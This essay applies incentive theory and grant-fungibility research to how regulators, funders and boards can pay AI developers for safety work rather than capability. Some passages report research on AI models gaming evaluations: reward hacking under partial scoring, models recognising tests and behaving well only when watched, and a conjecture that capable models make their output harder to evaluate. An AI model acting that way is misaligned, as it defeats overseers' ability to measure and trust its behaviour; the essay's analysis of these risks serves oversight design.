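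A board can weaken the rewards it gives its own managers. A regulator or funder has a harder job because most of the reward for capability comes from customers and investors. Suppose those outsiders pay the developer 1 per unit of capability whatever the overseer does. If the overseer only declines to reward capability, the total reward stays at 1. To bring it down to the 0.29 in the second row, the overseer has to charge the developer 0.71 per unit, and to reach the −0.29 in the third row, it has to charge 1.29.

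Customers may also change what they offer when the overseer steps in. This is a case of *common agency*, in which several principals try to influence the same agent without coordinating. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) proved in *Common Agency* that risk-neutral principals together bring about whatever action the agent takes at the lowest possible cost. But that action is the best available only if the principals, acting as one, could have obtained the first-best action at the first-best cost. Hidden effort and a risk-averse developer usually rule that out, so the lack of coordination adds a further loss.

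The two-task example shows roughly how large that loss can be. Suppose customers care only about capability and the overseer cares only about safety, with p_s = 3. Both can reward or charge for measured capability, and both adjust their fixed payments so that the developer is just willing to deal with them. If each sets its rate in its own interest, taking the other's as given, customers pay 1.15 per unit and the overseer charges 1.35. The developer's net reward is then −0.2 per unit, compared with −0.29 if the two had agreed on it together, and it provides 30 percent less additional safety work than it would under that agreement.

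The overseer doesn't discourage capability work further because each unit it discourages costs the developer 1.15 in customer payments, which the overseer has to make up to keep the developer in the deal. A funder has to do this but a regulator doesn't, since a company can't easily refuse to be regulated, although it may move or lobby. Much of the money in the example also achieves nothing, because customers pay the developer 1.15 per unit of capability and the overseer takes it back.

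### When the total is fixed

In the two-task model, the developer can reduce its total effort. With a reward of −0.29, capability effort falls by 0.38 but safety effort rises by only 0.19, so total effort falls by 0.19. Staff can slow down in this way, but if the developer keeps a fixed stock of chips busy, any chip-hour it doesn't spend on capability goes to another use. In the 100-unit example, the only other use is safety.

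The fixed budget simplifies the overseer's problem. Suppose the developer divides 100 units of work, with c going to capability and 100 − c to safety, and the overseer pays b_c per unit of capability work and b_s per unit of safety work. The developer's payment is b_c·c + b_s(100 − c), or 100b_s + (b_c − b_s)c. The division of the budget affects only the second term, so only the difference between the two rewards can influence it. Raising both rewards by the same amount gives the developer more money but no reason to divide the budget differently.

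In the example, the developer puts 10 units into safety and the overseer wants 20. With 20 units in safety and 80 in capability, moving one more unit to safety would make the developer gain 0.112 and lose 0.168 of its own value, so an incentive of 0.056 per unit is enough to keep it there. The overseer can either pay 0.056 for each unit of safety, which costs 1.12 in total, or charge 0.056 for each unit of capability, which brings in 4.47. Both lead to the same division, but the developer would much prefer the payment.

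Noise is a reason to combine a payment for safety with a charge on capability. The difference between the two rewards determines how the developer divides the budget, but the developer bears risk on each reward separately. If the errors in measuring safety and capability are unrelated, and the safety errors have nine times the variance, the developer bears the least risk when nine-tenths of a given difference comes from the charge on capability and one-tenth from the payment for safety. The noisier the safety measure, the more an overseer should rely on reducing the reward for capability.

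In this example, the developer values both capability and safety, with diminishing returns, so it doesn't switch from spending everything on capability to spending everything on safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a more extreme case, in which the agent cares only about its pay and its total effort. The agent puts all its effort into the task with the higher reward, so an overseer who wants some of both has to make the rewards equal. If the overseer can't reward one task at all, it shouldn't reward the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders a bonus for finishing on time. A builder with such a bonus might rush the details that are hard to specify, so the homeowner does better with a fixed price even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

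*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the fixed-total version to AI models. The agent is a model in training that divides a limited amount of computation among the qualities of its output. An evaluation system scores only some of these qualities. The model's behaviour depends partly on the scores and partly on what its designer wants. Wang and Huang prove that the model puts too little computation into the unscored qualities, or at best the right amount.

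A modest reward can greatly change how effort is divided. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable and have square-root returns, and the scores account for half of the model's motivation. If the evaluation scores only one quality, at its true value, that quality has a weight of 1 and the other 0.5. Effort is proportional to the square of the weight, so the model divides its effort 80 to 20 instead of 50 to 50. A developer with the same mixture of motives would divide its budget the same way.

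All this assumes the overseer can count units of real safety work. If it counts whatever the developer calls safety work, the developer can earn the whole difference by relabelling capability work as safety work.

### Paying for safety results

The alternative is to reward safety directly, with a score. The score may be noisy, and even a perfectly precise score can measure the wrong thing. The economist George Baker analysed this problem in 1992, and Holmström illustrates it with a simple case. The principal values one activity, but a second activity, which Holmström calls manipulation, raises the score just as much.

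Suppose a safety score equals e_s + k·e_c, where k is how much capability work raises it, and the overseer wants to pay only for safety. Each effort costs half its square, the two costs don't interact, and there is no noise. For a reward of b, the developer provides b units of safety effort and kb units of capability effort. The joint gain is b − ½(1 + k²)b², which is largest at

b = 1 / (1 + k²)

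The overseer can get the same fraction of the first-best gain. With k = 1, Holmström's case, the best reward is half the value of safety work, and the overseer gets half the possible gain. With k = 2, both fractions fall to a fifth. Paying the full value at k = 1 would yield no gain, because the cost of the useless effort would cancel the benefit of the useful effort. These results don't depend on risk aversion or luck.

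Many real safety tests probably have a large k. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) scored several dozen language models on capability, using standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and compared those scores with the models' results on safety tests. Results on some popular safety tests, including tests of ethical judgement and truthfulness, were strongly and positively correlated with capability, but results on others, such as some tests of bias, were not. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

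A correlation between safety scores and capability across models strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that a developer could raise its safety score with ordinary capability work. The test can still be useful, because a model that understands instructions better may really be safer in some ways. But customers already pay for that improvement, so an overseer who rewards it is mostly paying for work the developer would have done anyway.

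Better tests can reduce the problem. In 2025, some of the same researchers published MASK, a test that measures honesty separately from accuracy. It establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Larger models gave more accurate answers but weren't more honest. A truthfulness test that combined the two would have counted the gain in accuracy as a gain in safety.

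An overseer can also correct a poor score with a second one. If the safety score is e_s + 2e_c and a separate test measures e_c, the overseer can pay 1 for each point on the first and deduct 2 for each point on the second, so that the payment depends only on safety effort. In practice, the overseer rewards a developer whose model is safer than other models of the same capability. The correction is accurate only if the overseer has a good estimate of k, the weight on e_c (2 in this example), and the deduction gives the developer a reason to do badly on the capability test.

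A model's score can also overstate its safety if the model recognises tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can earn its developer the full reward. A developer that keeps adjusting training until the score improves may unintentionally select for good behaviour in situations that look like tests, because that is where it measures behaviour.

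Wang and Huang's theory depends on a number that measures how far scores, rather than the designer's real aims, determine a model's behaviour. They propose to estimate it by comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation. This comparison becomes hard to trust if the model can tell when it is being evaluated, or suspects that it always is. They also conjecture, but say they haven't proved, that above some level of capability models will put effort into making their output harder to evaluate. Even without this conjecture, the theory gives an overseer reason to be most careful with large rewards for test scores when the models are most capable.

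### A developer that doesn't mind risk

Yoo and Giannetti reach a much more hopeful result in *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability*. In their model, a user hires a developer to build an AI system, and the developer chooses high or low effort on aligning it with ethical goals. High effort costs the developer more but makes good outcomes more likely. The user can't see the effort, but Yoo and Giannetti prove that if the developer is risk-neutral, both sides do as well as they would if the user could see it.

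The contract applies the exception that Harris and Raviv found for risk-neutral agents to AI alignment. The developer receives the whole benefit of the system, π, and pays the user a fixed price, α:

w = π − α

The user sets α as high as the developer will accept. The arrangement works only if the developer can pay for its losses. Suppose a system yields 30 units of benefit in a normal year and a loss of 970 in a year with a serious accident. Careful work costs 4 and lowers the chance of an accident from 2 to 1 percent. It is worth doing because it avoids an expected loss of 10. The expected benefit of a careful system, after the cost of care, is 16, so the user can charge up to 16.

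With α at 16, the developer earns 14 in a normal year and owes 986 after an accident. If it can pay, it takes care. But if it can lose at most 200 before it goes bankrupt, an accident leaves it only 214 worse off than a normal year. Lowering the chance of an accident by one percentage point is then worth about 2.1 to the developer, less than the 4 it costs, so it skips the careful work even though it is still indifferent to risk. For the developer to take care in this example, it would need to be able to lose at least 386.

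The same limit applies to very harsh penalties. Holmström describes a case, due to James Mirrlees, in which noise is normally distributed and an extremely bad result is overwhelming evidence of low effort. A principal can then get arbitrarily close to the first-best outcome with flat pay and a penalty for only the very worst results, even when the agent dislikes risk. But the closer the principal gets, the rarer and larger the penalty must be, and it eventually exceeds what any company can pay.

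The other assumption is that the outcome is *contractible*, meaning both sides can observe it and a court could enforce a payment based on it. Yoo and Giannetti's π includes all the benefits of ethical alignment. A customer might be able to measure some of these, such as fewer complaints. The value of an attack that never happened, or of a model that would have stayed honest in a situation nobody tested, doesn't appear in any account. If π leaves out these unmeasured benefits, the developer owns the measured part and neglects the rest.

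Risk neutrality doesn't solve that problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their results don't require a risk-averse agent, because making the agent the owner of the outcome fails when the principal can't observe enough of what it values. This is probably the more serious objection for AI safety. Insurance or required reserves could increase the amount a developer is able to lose, but the overseer still couldn't tell whether the safety work was good.

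The contract also looks odd for a regulator. The regulator would have to pass on to the developer the full social benefit of a safe model and the full harm of an unsafe one, and also charge the developer a fee. Liability makes the developer bear part of the harm, and fines can add a little more, but both depend on someone tracing the harm to the developer.

### Using rules where rewards must be weak

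An employer who rewards results weakly because they are hard to measure can still keep control by limiting what else the employee does with work time. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the weaker the reward for the main task, the more outside activities the employer should forbid. This is why a salesperson on commission, who loses income by wasting time, can usually run errands during the day, while a clerk on a fixed salary can't.

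They also assume that banning an activity is easier than rationing it. An office can enforce a rule against personal phone calls more easily than a rule that such calls may take up 2 percent of the day. A board could probably enforce a ban on lending safety researchers to product teams before a launch more easily than it could limit such loans to 10 percent of the researchers' time. The ban will sometimes stop useful work, which the board should accept only because it has no good way to pay for what it wants.

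Another option is to give the two kinds of work to different people. Strong rewards for one group then don't draw the other away from its task, which is one argument for separate safety teams. Separation works less well if the capability team can still borrow the safety team's chips.

### Signs that a reward is too strong

The clearest sign that a measure is rewarded too strongly is that it improves while the results it is meant to track do not. Holmström describes how Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales daily and kept raising their targets. Some managers opened accounts in customers' names without the customers' knowledge. The number of accounts rose, but the false ones earned the bank only about $2.6 million, while the penalties came to $185 million and the damage to its reputation was far greater. For an AI developer, the equivalent is a safety score that rises from one model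 to the next while users keep reporting the same failures.

Sudden jumps in scores are suspicious too. In Atlanta's public schools, investigators looked into test results that had risen or fallen by extraordinary amounts in a single year. They found that 44 of 56 schools had cheated and that 178 teachers and principals had corrected pupils' answers. An overseer could look for safety scores that rise sharply just before a payment depends on them, then drop on new questions about the same behaviour. Scores that cluster just above a threshold are also suspicious.

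Other damage occurs in unscored work. Holmström thinks pressure on BP's exploration arm to be more aggressive was probably one cause of its oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Successful exploration is easy to measure, whereas a slightly late repair to a backup system seems harmless on any given day. At an AI developer, an overseer might find monitoring alerts that nobody has read, known flaws left unfixed through several releases, or researchers who have stopped reporting problems they find outside the official tests.

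These signs can appear even when no money depends on a score. Holmström notes that employees want to impress their superiors, so a performance indicator can strongly change behaviour even with a small bonus or none. A regulator that publishes a safety ranking, or a chief executive who opens every meeting with the same chart, has created a reward and should watch for these signs.

The two-task model suggests that an overseer who discovers cheating should first lower the reward for the measured result. The usual reaction is to punish the cheating and keep the target, but people who cheat in such cases often say they felt excessive pressure to perform. If that pressure stays the same, others will probably look for a way to game the measure that is harder to detect. If the score falls after the reward is lowered, but incidents and unannounced tests don't get worse, the reward was mostly raising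 the score without improving the underlying work.

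## Choosing between lump-sum, itemised and matching funding

If no measure of safety results is good enough to reward strongly, an overseer can pay for the work itself. *Lump-sum funding* is money or compute with no conditions on its use. *Itemised funding*, also called an earmark, is for a named purpose. With *matching funding*, the overseer pays a fixed fraction of each unit the developer spends on safety. In the 100-unit example, the most expensive form costs sixteen times as much as the cheapest for the same amount of safety work, but this difference holds only if the overseer can tell safety work from capability work.

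Lump-sum, itemised and matching funding all go into the developer's research budget, not to its shareholders, so the developer can spend the money only on safety or capability work.

### Getting from 10 units to 20

The developer in the example maximises 3√c + √s, so it puts a tenth of any budget it controls freely into safety. A lump sum of L units therefore gives

s = (100 + L) / 10

The overseer has to pay 100 units to raise safety work, s, from 10 to 20. This doubles the developer's budget, and nine-tenths of the new money goes into capability work, which rises from 90 to 180.

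An earmark of E units obliges the developer to spend at least E on safety but leaves its own 100 units free. Suppose E is 5. With 105 units in total, the developer wants 10.5 in safety, so it spends the overseer's 5, adds 5.5 of its own and moves 4.5 units of its own money into capability. A lump sum of 5 would have had the same result. This ability to undo an earmark by moving one's own resources is called *fungibility*. The earmark starts to matter when it exceeds what the developer would have spent on safety out of the larger budget:

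E > (100 + E) / 10, or E > 11.1

By then the developer has withdrawn all its own money from safety, and each further unit of earmark adds a full unit of safety work. An earmark of 20 produces 20 units of safety work. The developer spends all 100 of its own units on capability, 10 more than before, so half of the grant has in effect paid for capability work.

Under a match at rate m, each unit of safety costs the developer only p = 1 − m. It keeps adding safety work until its last unit of money does equally well in either use:

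1 / (2p√s) = 3 / (2√c), so c = 9p²s

The developer's own spending, c + ps, must equal 100, which gives (9p² + p)s = 100. For s = 20, p is about 0.69. The overseer pays 31 percent of the 20 units, or 6.2, and the developer pays the other 13.8. Capability work falls from 90 units to 86.2 because the developer now spends more of its own money on safety. *The Flypaper Effect* (Inman, 2008), a review of research on government grants, likewise distinguishes a lump sum, which makes the recipient richer, from a match, which makes the funded activity cheaper.

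An overseer that knows what the developer would have done anyway can pay even less. A 32 percent match on only the units above the tenth also produces 20 units, at a cost of 3.2. An all-or-nothing grant would cost less still, since 1.9 units would be just enough for the developer to accept the condition that its total safety work reach 20.

One weakness of matching is that its effect depends on how much the developer already cares about safety. If the developer's weight on safety were 0.5 instead of 1, it would put only 2.7 units into safety without a match, and the 31 percent match would raise that to 5.6. To reach 20 units, the overseer would have to offer a 64 percent match, at a cost of 12.8. An earmark of 20 produces 20 units at either weight, so an overseer that knows little about the developer's priorities may reasonably accept the earmark's higher cost.

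### When the developer can relabel

These costs apply when the overseer pays only for real safety work. If the developer can freely describe capability work as safety work, the earmark of 20 is equivalent to a lump sum of 20. The developer then divides 120 units as it likes and does 12 units of safety work.

The match becomes much more expensive because the developer labels all its work as safety and claims 31 percent of everything it spends. Its total budget T then satisfies T = 100 + 0.31T, so T is about 144.5. The overseer pays 44.5 and gets 14.5 units of safety.

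| Form | Cost to overseer | Safety | Capability | Cost per extra unit of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum of 100 | 100 | 20 | 180 | 10 |
| Earmark of 20 | 20 | 20 | 100 | 2 |
| Match of 31 percent | 6.2 | 20 | 86.2 | 0.6 |
| Earmark of 20, free relabelling | 20 | 12 | 108 | 10 |
| Match of 31 percent, free relabelling | 44.5 | 14.5 | 130.1 | 10 |

When relabelling is free, an extra unit of safety costs 10 units under every form of funding, because every form then acts as a lump sum. The form that is cheapest without relabelling is also the one whose cost rises most. A cap on the total payment limits the loss. If the overseer had capped the match at 6.2 units, the developer could still have relabelled everything, but the overseer would have lost no more than 6.2 units. The cap must leave room for growth, because a match that stops at the tenth unit pays the developer for work it was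 already doing and gives it no reason to do more.

Completely free relabelling is an extreme case. Suppose the developer can pass off exactly 5 units of capability work as safety, perhaps because one large project is ambiguous. Under the earmark, those 5 units count towards the required 20, and real safety work falls to 15. Under the match, the developer collects about 1.5 units for the ambiguous project but can earn more only by doing more real safety work. It does 20.3 units, and the overseer's cost rises from 6.2 to 7.8.

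Matching funding can work despite some false claims, as long as the developer can't make more of them at will. The overseer should therefore ask whether it could tell that the next unit of safety work is real, for instance by comparing chip logs with project records. Being able to verify every unit already claimed matters less.

None of the three forms rewards quality, since a chip-hour on a careless experiment earns the same match as one on a good experiment.

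### Whether money sticks where it lands

Economists have closely studied what governments do with grants from other governments. The theory is the one in the example. In *Towards a predictive theory of intergovernmental grants*, Bradford and Oates (1971) argue that a grant to a local government has the same effect as cash paid to its residents. Knight (2000), in *The Flypaper Effect Unstuck*, shows why with a simple model of a US state. Residents' income M and federal grants A enter the state's budget as a single sum, M + A. If the state wants to spend a share β of any extra money on public services, a dollar of grant raises spending on them by β dollars, as a dollar of income would, and taxpayers keep the rest. This holds even if the grant is for a named purpose, provided the state would have spent more than the grant on that purpose anyway.

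*The Flypaper Effect* (Hines and Thaler, 1995) says that, in theory, an unconditional grant should raise public spending by 5 to 10 cents per dollar in most states. Many studies have found much larger effects, some close to a full dollar. Inman's summary of the usual estimates is that public spending rises by 2 to 5 cents for each additional dollar of residents' income, but by 30 cents to a dollar for each additional dollar of grants. Arthur Okun called this the *flypaper effect*, because money seems to stick where it hits.

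If the effect is real, it helps the overseer, because money put into the safety budget would tend to stay there even when the developer could move it.

Knight suspected that much of it was an illusion. Legislators bargain over grants, and those whose states want highways most try hardest to get highway money. His example is the Big Dig, a project to put a Boston highway underground. Federal grants and state highway spending in Massachusetts had a correlation of 0.94, but the state's wish to complete the project drove both. A funder of AI safety could make the same mistake if it credits its grants for the safety work its grantees do, because the laboratories that apply may be the ones already keen on safety.

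To separate the two explanations, Knight looked at changes in grants that came from a state's political power in Congress, such as its seats on transport committees. Most of the flypaper effect disappeared in the published version, Knight (2002), *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending*, where a dollar of highway grants raised highway spending by only about 12 cents. The estimate was very imprecise, with a standard error of 42 cents, so the data were compatible with anything from no effect to about 94 cents.

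Leduc and Wilson (2022), in *The Road of Federal Infrastructure Spending Passes Through the States*, reproduced Knight's near-zero result and then overturned it. The effect rose to 53 cents when they allowed for national events in each year, such as recessions, and to $1.56 when they extended the data from 1997 to 2018. Measures of political power predicted grants poorly, so they also used the formulas by which the federal government divides highway money, which are much better predictors. This gave an effect of $1.17, or about $1.30 over six years. States therefore seem to spend highway grants on highways rather than use them to replace their own highway spending.

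Other grants have a smaller effect on spending. Inman describes several studies of grants that changed for reasons unrelated to local wishes. US school districts spent all of an increase in federal education aid in the first year, but returned most of it to taxpayers within three years. States spent about 20 cents of each dollar from a settlement with the tobacco industry on tobacco control, but almost nothing from an extra dollar of income. In New Hampshire, where residents vote directly on local budgets, *Taxation with representation* estimates that about 92 cents of each grant dollar went to tax cuts, almost exactly as Bradford and Oates would predict.

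The New Hampshire result fits a political explanation, the one Inman finds most promising. Voters can't fully control the officials who spend on their behalf, so officials keep grant money in public programmes when voters would prefer a tax cut. In New York, large school districts spent all of each grant dollar while small ones treated grants much like income, perhaps because voters can watch a small district more closely.

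People can also leave money in the pot it was assigned to simply because they think about each pot separately. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2009), in *Mental Accounting in Portfolio Choice*, studied a firm that contributed to its employees' retirement savings. At first the firm decided how to invest its own contributions, and employees ignored them when investing theirs. When the firm later let employees choose both at once, they began to treat the two as a single sum. An earmark is therefore likely to work better if the person who controls the rest of the budget doesn't set both amounts in the same meeting.

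### Earmarks in foreign aid

Foreign aid is closer to the overseer's problem, because donors often specify what their money is for and worry that the recipient will shift its own money elsewhere. *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid* (Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu, 1998) compared sector-specific loans with government spending in developing countries from 1971 to 1990. Governments that received loans for agriculture, education or energy cut their own spending on those sectors. Only loans for transport and communication raised spending on the sector by the full amount of the loan.

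Estimates of how much health aid displaces governments' own health spending vary widely. *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2013) discusses one study in which governments cut their spending by at least 43 cents for each dollar of aid, and another in which the estimated cut was 14 cents in low-income countries. Some countries raised their own spending when aid rose. The statistics are difficult, and Batniji and Bendavid retracted their earlier criticism of the 43-cent figure because of errors in their model.

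A more recent study, *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing* (Federspiel and Borghi, 2026), covers 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. It finds that a 1 percent rise in health aid paid through the government is followed by a 0.026 percent fall in the government's own health spending the next year, or roughly 16 cents per dollar of aid at the sample's average levels. Aid that went through charities and private organisations had no such effect, probably because governments adjust their budgets only to money they expect. The result for government-channelled aid did not hold in every check, so its size is uncertain. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* (Van de Sijpe, 2013) had already shown that estimates go wrong when they mix the two channels, which may explain some of the earlier disagreement.

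An AI overseer can copy the second channel by funding safety researchers outside the developer. But these researchers lack much of what makes safety work inside the developer valuable, such as access to unreleased models, unless the developer agrees to provide it.

Displacement may do little harm in health aid. A 2025 review, *The impact of official development assistance for health on health outcomes*, notes that the few studies of the question found that people's health was no worse where aid was fungible. A government that moves its own money out of health may spend it on clean water or schools. At an AI developer, the displaced money goes to capability work. That is only a partial loss for the overseer in the 100-unit example, but it defeats the purpose of an overseer who is trying to slow capability work.

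Donors can defend themselves by requiring the recipient to keep spending what it spent before. In the example, a grant of 10 on condition that the developer keeps spending its own 10 would give 20 units of safety for half the price of the earmark. Feyzioglu and colleagues explain why such conditions rarely work well. The recipient's resources change from year to year, so last year's spending is a poor guide to what it would have spent this year without the grant. Several donors may also fund the same sector without coordinating, and some aid never appears in the budget.

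The first of these difficulties is far worse in AI. Suppose the developer's own budget doubles from 100 units to 200, so that it would now put 20 into safety without any grant. The condition requires last year's 10 plus the grant of 10, which is also 20, so the developer can meet it without spending more on safety than it would have anyway. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so last year's figure would already be out of date when the overseer wrote the contract. Setting the condition as a share of the developer's current budget avoids this problem, but the overseer then has to know the budget.

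### Budgets that expire

An earmark usually comes with a deadline. Most US federal agencies must commit their money by the end of the financial year or return it to the Treasury. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that agencies spend 4.9 times as much on outside purchases in the last week of the year as in an average week before it.

Their explanation is that an agency can't know early in the year what emergencies will come up later, so it holds some money back. If the emergencies don't happen, it spends the reserve on whatever is available before the money becomes worthless to it. The rush therefore lowers the quality of spending as well as raising the volume, even if no one is careless.

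Liebman and Mahoney examined 686 large information technology projects, worth $130 billion, that agencies had rated using their chief information officers' judgement and data on cost and delays. The odds of a lower rating were 2.2 to 5.6 times higher for projects that began in the last week of the year. The Justice Department, which has special permission to carry over unused technology money, had no year-end rush in its technology spending. Only 3.4 percent of that spending fell in the last week, compared with 9.3 percent of its other spending. Its year-end technology projects weren't rated lower either, although that finding rests on a small number of contracts.

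Chip time complicates the problem because nobody can store it. A safety team with a monthly allotment has to use it, lend it out or leave the chips idle. If the team loses whatever time it doesn't use, it will probably run large experiments of little value in the last few days of the month. The developer can avoid this by giving the team credit for the chips it releases, to be redeemed in a later month.

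Such a credit works only if the team can trust that saving hours won't shrink its later budget. In Liebman and Mahoney's model, if Congress cuts next year's budget by as much as an agency carries over, the agency has no reason to save. A safety team will have no reason to save either if managers treat its unused hours as proof that it has too many. Credits also tempt a developer to postpone safety work indefinitely, and safety work may be worth more when done early. A short grace period would limit the delay. Liebman and Mahoney calculate that such a period would give agencies almost three-quarters of the benefit of unlimited carry-over, because it lets them avoid the worst purchases.

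### The case for loose research grants

Tight conditions can also damage research by discouraging people from trying things that may fail. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) analyses this with a model of a researcher who, in each of two periods, can shirk, use a familiar method or try a new one.

Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method is equally likely to be good, in which case it succeeds 80 percent of the time, or useless, in which case it never does. The first attempt with the new method therefore succeeds only 40 percent of the time. But the researcher can learn from it, keeping the new method after a success and going back to the familiar one after a failure. The expected number of successes over the two periods is

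- familiar method twice: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00
- new method first: 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.02

Trying the new method is slightly better than using the familiar one. But if the funder ends the grant after a failure in the first period, the familiar method gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 expected successes and the new one gives 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.72, so a researcher who cares about successes will choose the familiar method. If the funder commits to both periods and rewards only success in the second, the new method is clearly better, with a 62 percent chance of reward compared with 50 percent for the familiar one.

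Manso proves a more general version, in which the best contract for encouraging new methods tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for later success. The contract also needs a long commitment, and quick feedback so that the researcher knows whether an experiment worked before deciding what to do next. A researcher who does badly and then well earns more than one who does the reverse.

This differs greatly from unconditional funding, because the researcher can also shirk. Manso finds that threatening to end a grant has no clear effect on exploration, since the threat discourages both shirking and risk-taking. The harder it is to see effort, the more the overseer has to rely on the later reward.

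A laboratory experiment by Manso and Florian Ederer provides some support for the theory. Participants managed an imaginary lemonade stand and had to search for a good location. InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation* reports that 80 percent of those whose contract tolerated early failure ended at the best location, compared with 60 percent on a fixed wage and 40 percent on ordinary performance pay.

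*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, with similarly accomplished scientists on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). HHMI supports selected biologists for long periods, gives them wide freedom and tolerates early failure. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more definite plans. The HHMI group published highly cited papers at a much higher rate.

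The comparison is hard to interpret because HHMI tries to pick scientists who are about to do outstanding work. Azoulay and colleagues matched the two groups on past achievements, but HHMI's selectors may have noticed promise that no publication record shows. If they did, some of the difference would have appeared under any kind of grant. The research blog Nintil suggests that the reported effect may be too large to be true, and that a scheme built around a small elite is unlikely to work for many more scientists. HHMI's terms also come as a package, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the length of the grant, the freedom and the tolerance of failure.

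The evidence is decent support for the claim that frequent reviews discourage bold research. It is weak support for any particular length of grant.

### Applying the evidence to AI companies

In a state government, voters, legislators and departments each defend their own money. At an AI developer, a few people may control most of the research compute, as the two research leaders at OpenAI do, and they can see all its uses at once. That arrangement is more like New Hampshire's town budgets, or the employees who chose both parts of their retirement savings together, than like a large state highway department. Anthropic's description of its compute as a single fungible pool supports this comparison. An overseer should probably assume that a developer can undo an earmark quickly and completely if it wants to.

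The political explanation of the flypaper effect gives one reason for more optimism, because it depends on officials who want bigger programmes and have some power to keep them. A safety team could have a similar effect inside a company if it has its own budget, a respected leader and colleagues who would object to losing it. Large developers may have more of this internal politics than small ones, just as large school districts held on to more of their grants. Nobody appears to have measured this inside AI companies.

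Outside funders of AI safety mostly support academic groups, nonprofits and small research teams, while developers pay for their own safety work out of revenue. The funders tend to ask for defined deliverables when they don't yet trust a recipient, and to give general support when they do. A nonprofit that does only safety research has no capability work to divert money to, so a lump sum buys a full unit of safety work for each unit of funding, instead of the tenth of a unit it buys from the developer in the example. In that example, an earmark starts to bind when the grant reaches 11 percent of the developer's own budget, and most outside grants to a developer with billions in revenue would fall far below that level.

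Paying in chips instead of money makes a grant harder for the developer to undo only if the developer has few chips of its own. A funder that runs the computers itself can check that its chips are doing safety work, but it can't stop the developer from moving its own chips off the same project. A general discount on compute would be worse, since it works like a lump sum and could also speed up a race between developers.

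The findings about biologists apply best to individual safety researchers, whose work is also uncertain and slow to judge. They apply poorly to companies, because a developer given complete freedom spends nine-tenths of the money on capability, while an HHMI investigator still does biology. A long grant could also outlast the period it is meant for, since Gan's model covers only 18 months.

The two bodies of evidence can therefore support different funding terms at different levels of the same company. A board can hold the company to a set amount for safety and let the safety team choose its projects. The board would judge the team mainly on what the team learned over a long period, and wouldn't cut the team's compute after a failed experiment.

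### Which form to use

The choice depends mostly on what the overseer can recognise and on what else the recipient does.

| Situation | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient does only safety research | Lump sum, for as long as the work needs | The money has nowhere else to go, and researchers can take risks |
| The overseer can recognise safety work, and the developer already does a fair amount | Match, with a cap above the target | It costs least, and a few ambiguous projects do little harm |
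| The overseer can recognise safety work, but the developer does little of it or its priorities are unknown | Earmark well above what the developer would spend | The result doesn't depend on guessing the right matching rate |
| The overseer can't recognise safety work | Grants to outside researchers, or none | Each extra unit at the developer costs as much as under a lump sum |

A chief executive can use a match as well as a government can. At the 31 percent rate, a central pool would add about 45 chip-hours for every 100 that a research division gave to safety from its own allotment. Matching would be hard to run across a whole company at first, so a reasonable start would be one type of work that is hard to confuse with capability research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities.

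Itemised grants should favour work the developer wasn't already planning. Batniji and Bendavid suggest that health aid is less likely to displace government money when it extends existing programmes than when it pays for things the government already funds. The overseer can ask for the developer's safety plan before announcing a grant. After the announcement, the developer has a reason to leave out work it hopes the grant will cover.

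### How an earmark comes undone

A developer can undo an earmark without breaking any of its terms. In the example, the developer spends the 20 units as required but cuts its own safety spending from 10 units to zero. An auditor who checked only the receipts for the 20 units would find nothing wrong. Feyzioglu and colleagues likewise conclude that donors can learn little about what their aid achieved from the success of a funded project, and they recommend tying aid to the recipient's whole spending programme.

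The overseer should check what happened to the safety work it isn't funding. It is a bad sign if the developer charges existing staff to the grant without hiring replacements, or if the safety team loses access to the general compute pool soon after receiving its own allotment. A jump in capability spending of about the size of the grant is also suspicious, although a fast-growing company might have increased that spending anyway. The overseer should look at safety's share of the developer's own resources as well as the amount, because if the developer's budget doubles and its safety spending stays the same, safety's share has halved.

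These checks have to continue after the first report. The US school districts took three years to undo the effect of their extra federal aid, and an AI developer could do it faster because it plans its compute over much shorter periods.

The intended recipients of a grant can help the overseer check that it reaches them. When Uganda's central government sent grants to local schools, district officials at first kept 85 cents of each dollar. After the government published the amounts and gave village councils the power to monitor the spending, the officials' share fell to 15 cents, about what administration might cost. A developer's safety researchers are in a similar position to the schools. If the overseer tells them directly how much compute the grant provides and gives them a way to report back, they will notice within days if it doesn't arrive.

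## Balancing compute against staff

A safety team uses its funding for chips and people's time, but an overseer can measure only the chips well. Computers log chip use automatically. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that after the company restricted work on its new Astra model in August, the chips it assigned to training experiments with models of that class fell by 59.2 percent in a week. A company can also count its safety staff and the hours they work, but no company has a comparable measure of their ability or how much thought they put in. This tempts an overseer to write rules about compute but not about staff.

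### A rule on compute alone

Suppose a team's safety output is √(K·L), where K is compute and L is skilled staff effort. L depends on the number of staff and how hard and well they work. A unit of K costs the same as a unit of L. If K and L are both 10, output is 10.

An overseer who can see only K orders the developer to raise it to 20. If staff effort stayed at 10, output would rise to 14.1. But the developer can cut staff effort to 5, and output is then √(20 × 5), which is still 10. It can do this without dismissing anyone, by moving the team's best people to a capability project or letting product teams take up half of everyone's week. The developer now uses 25 units of resources to produce what it used to produce with 20.

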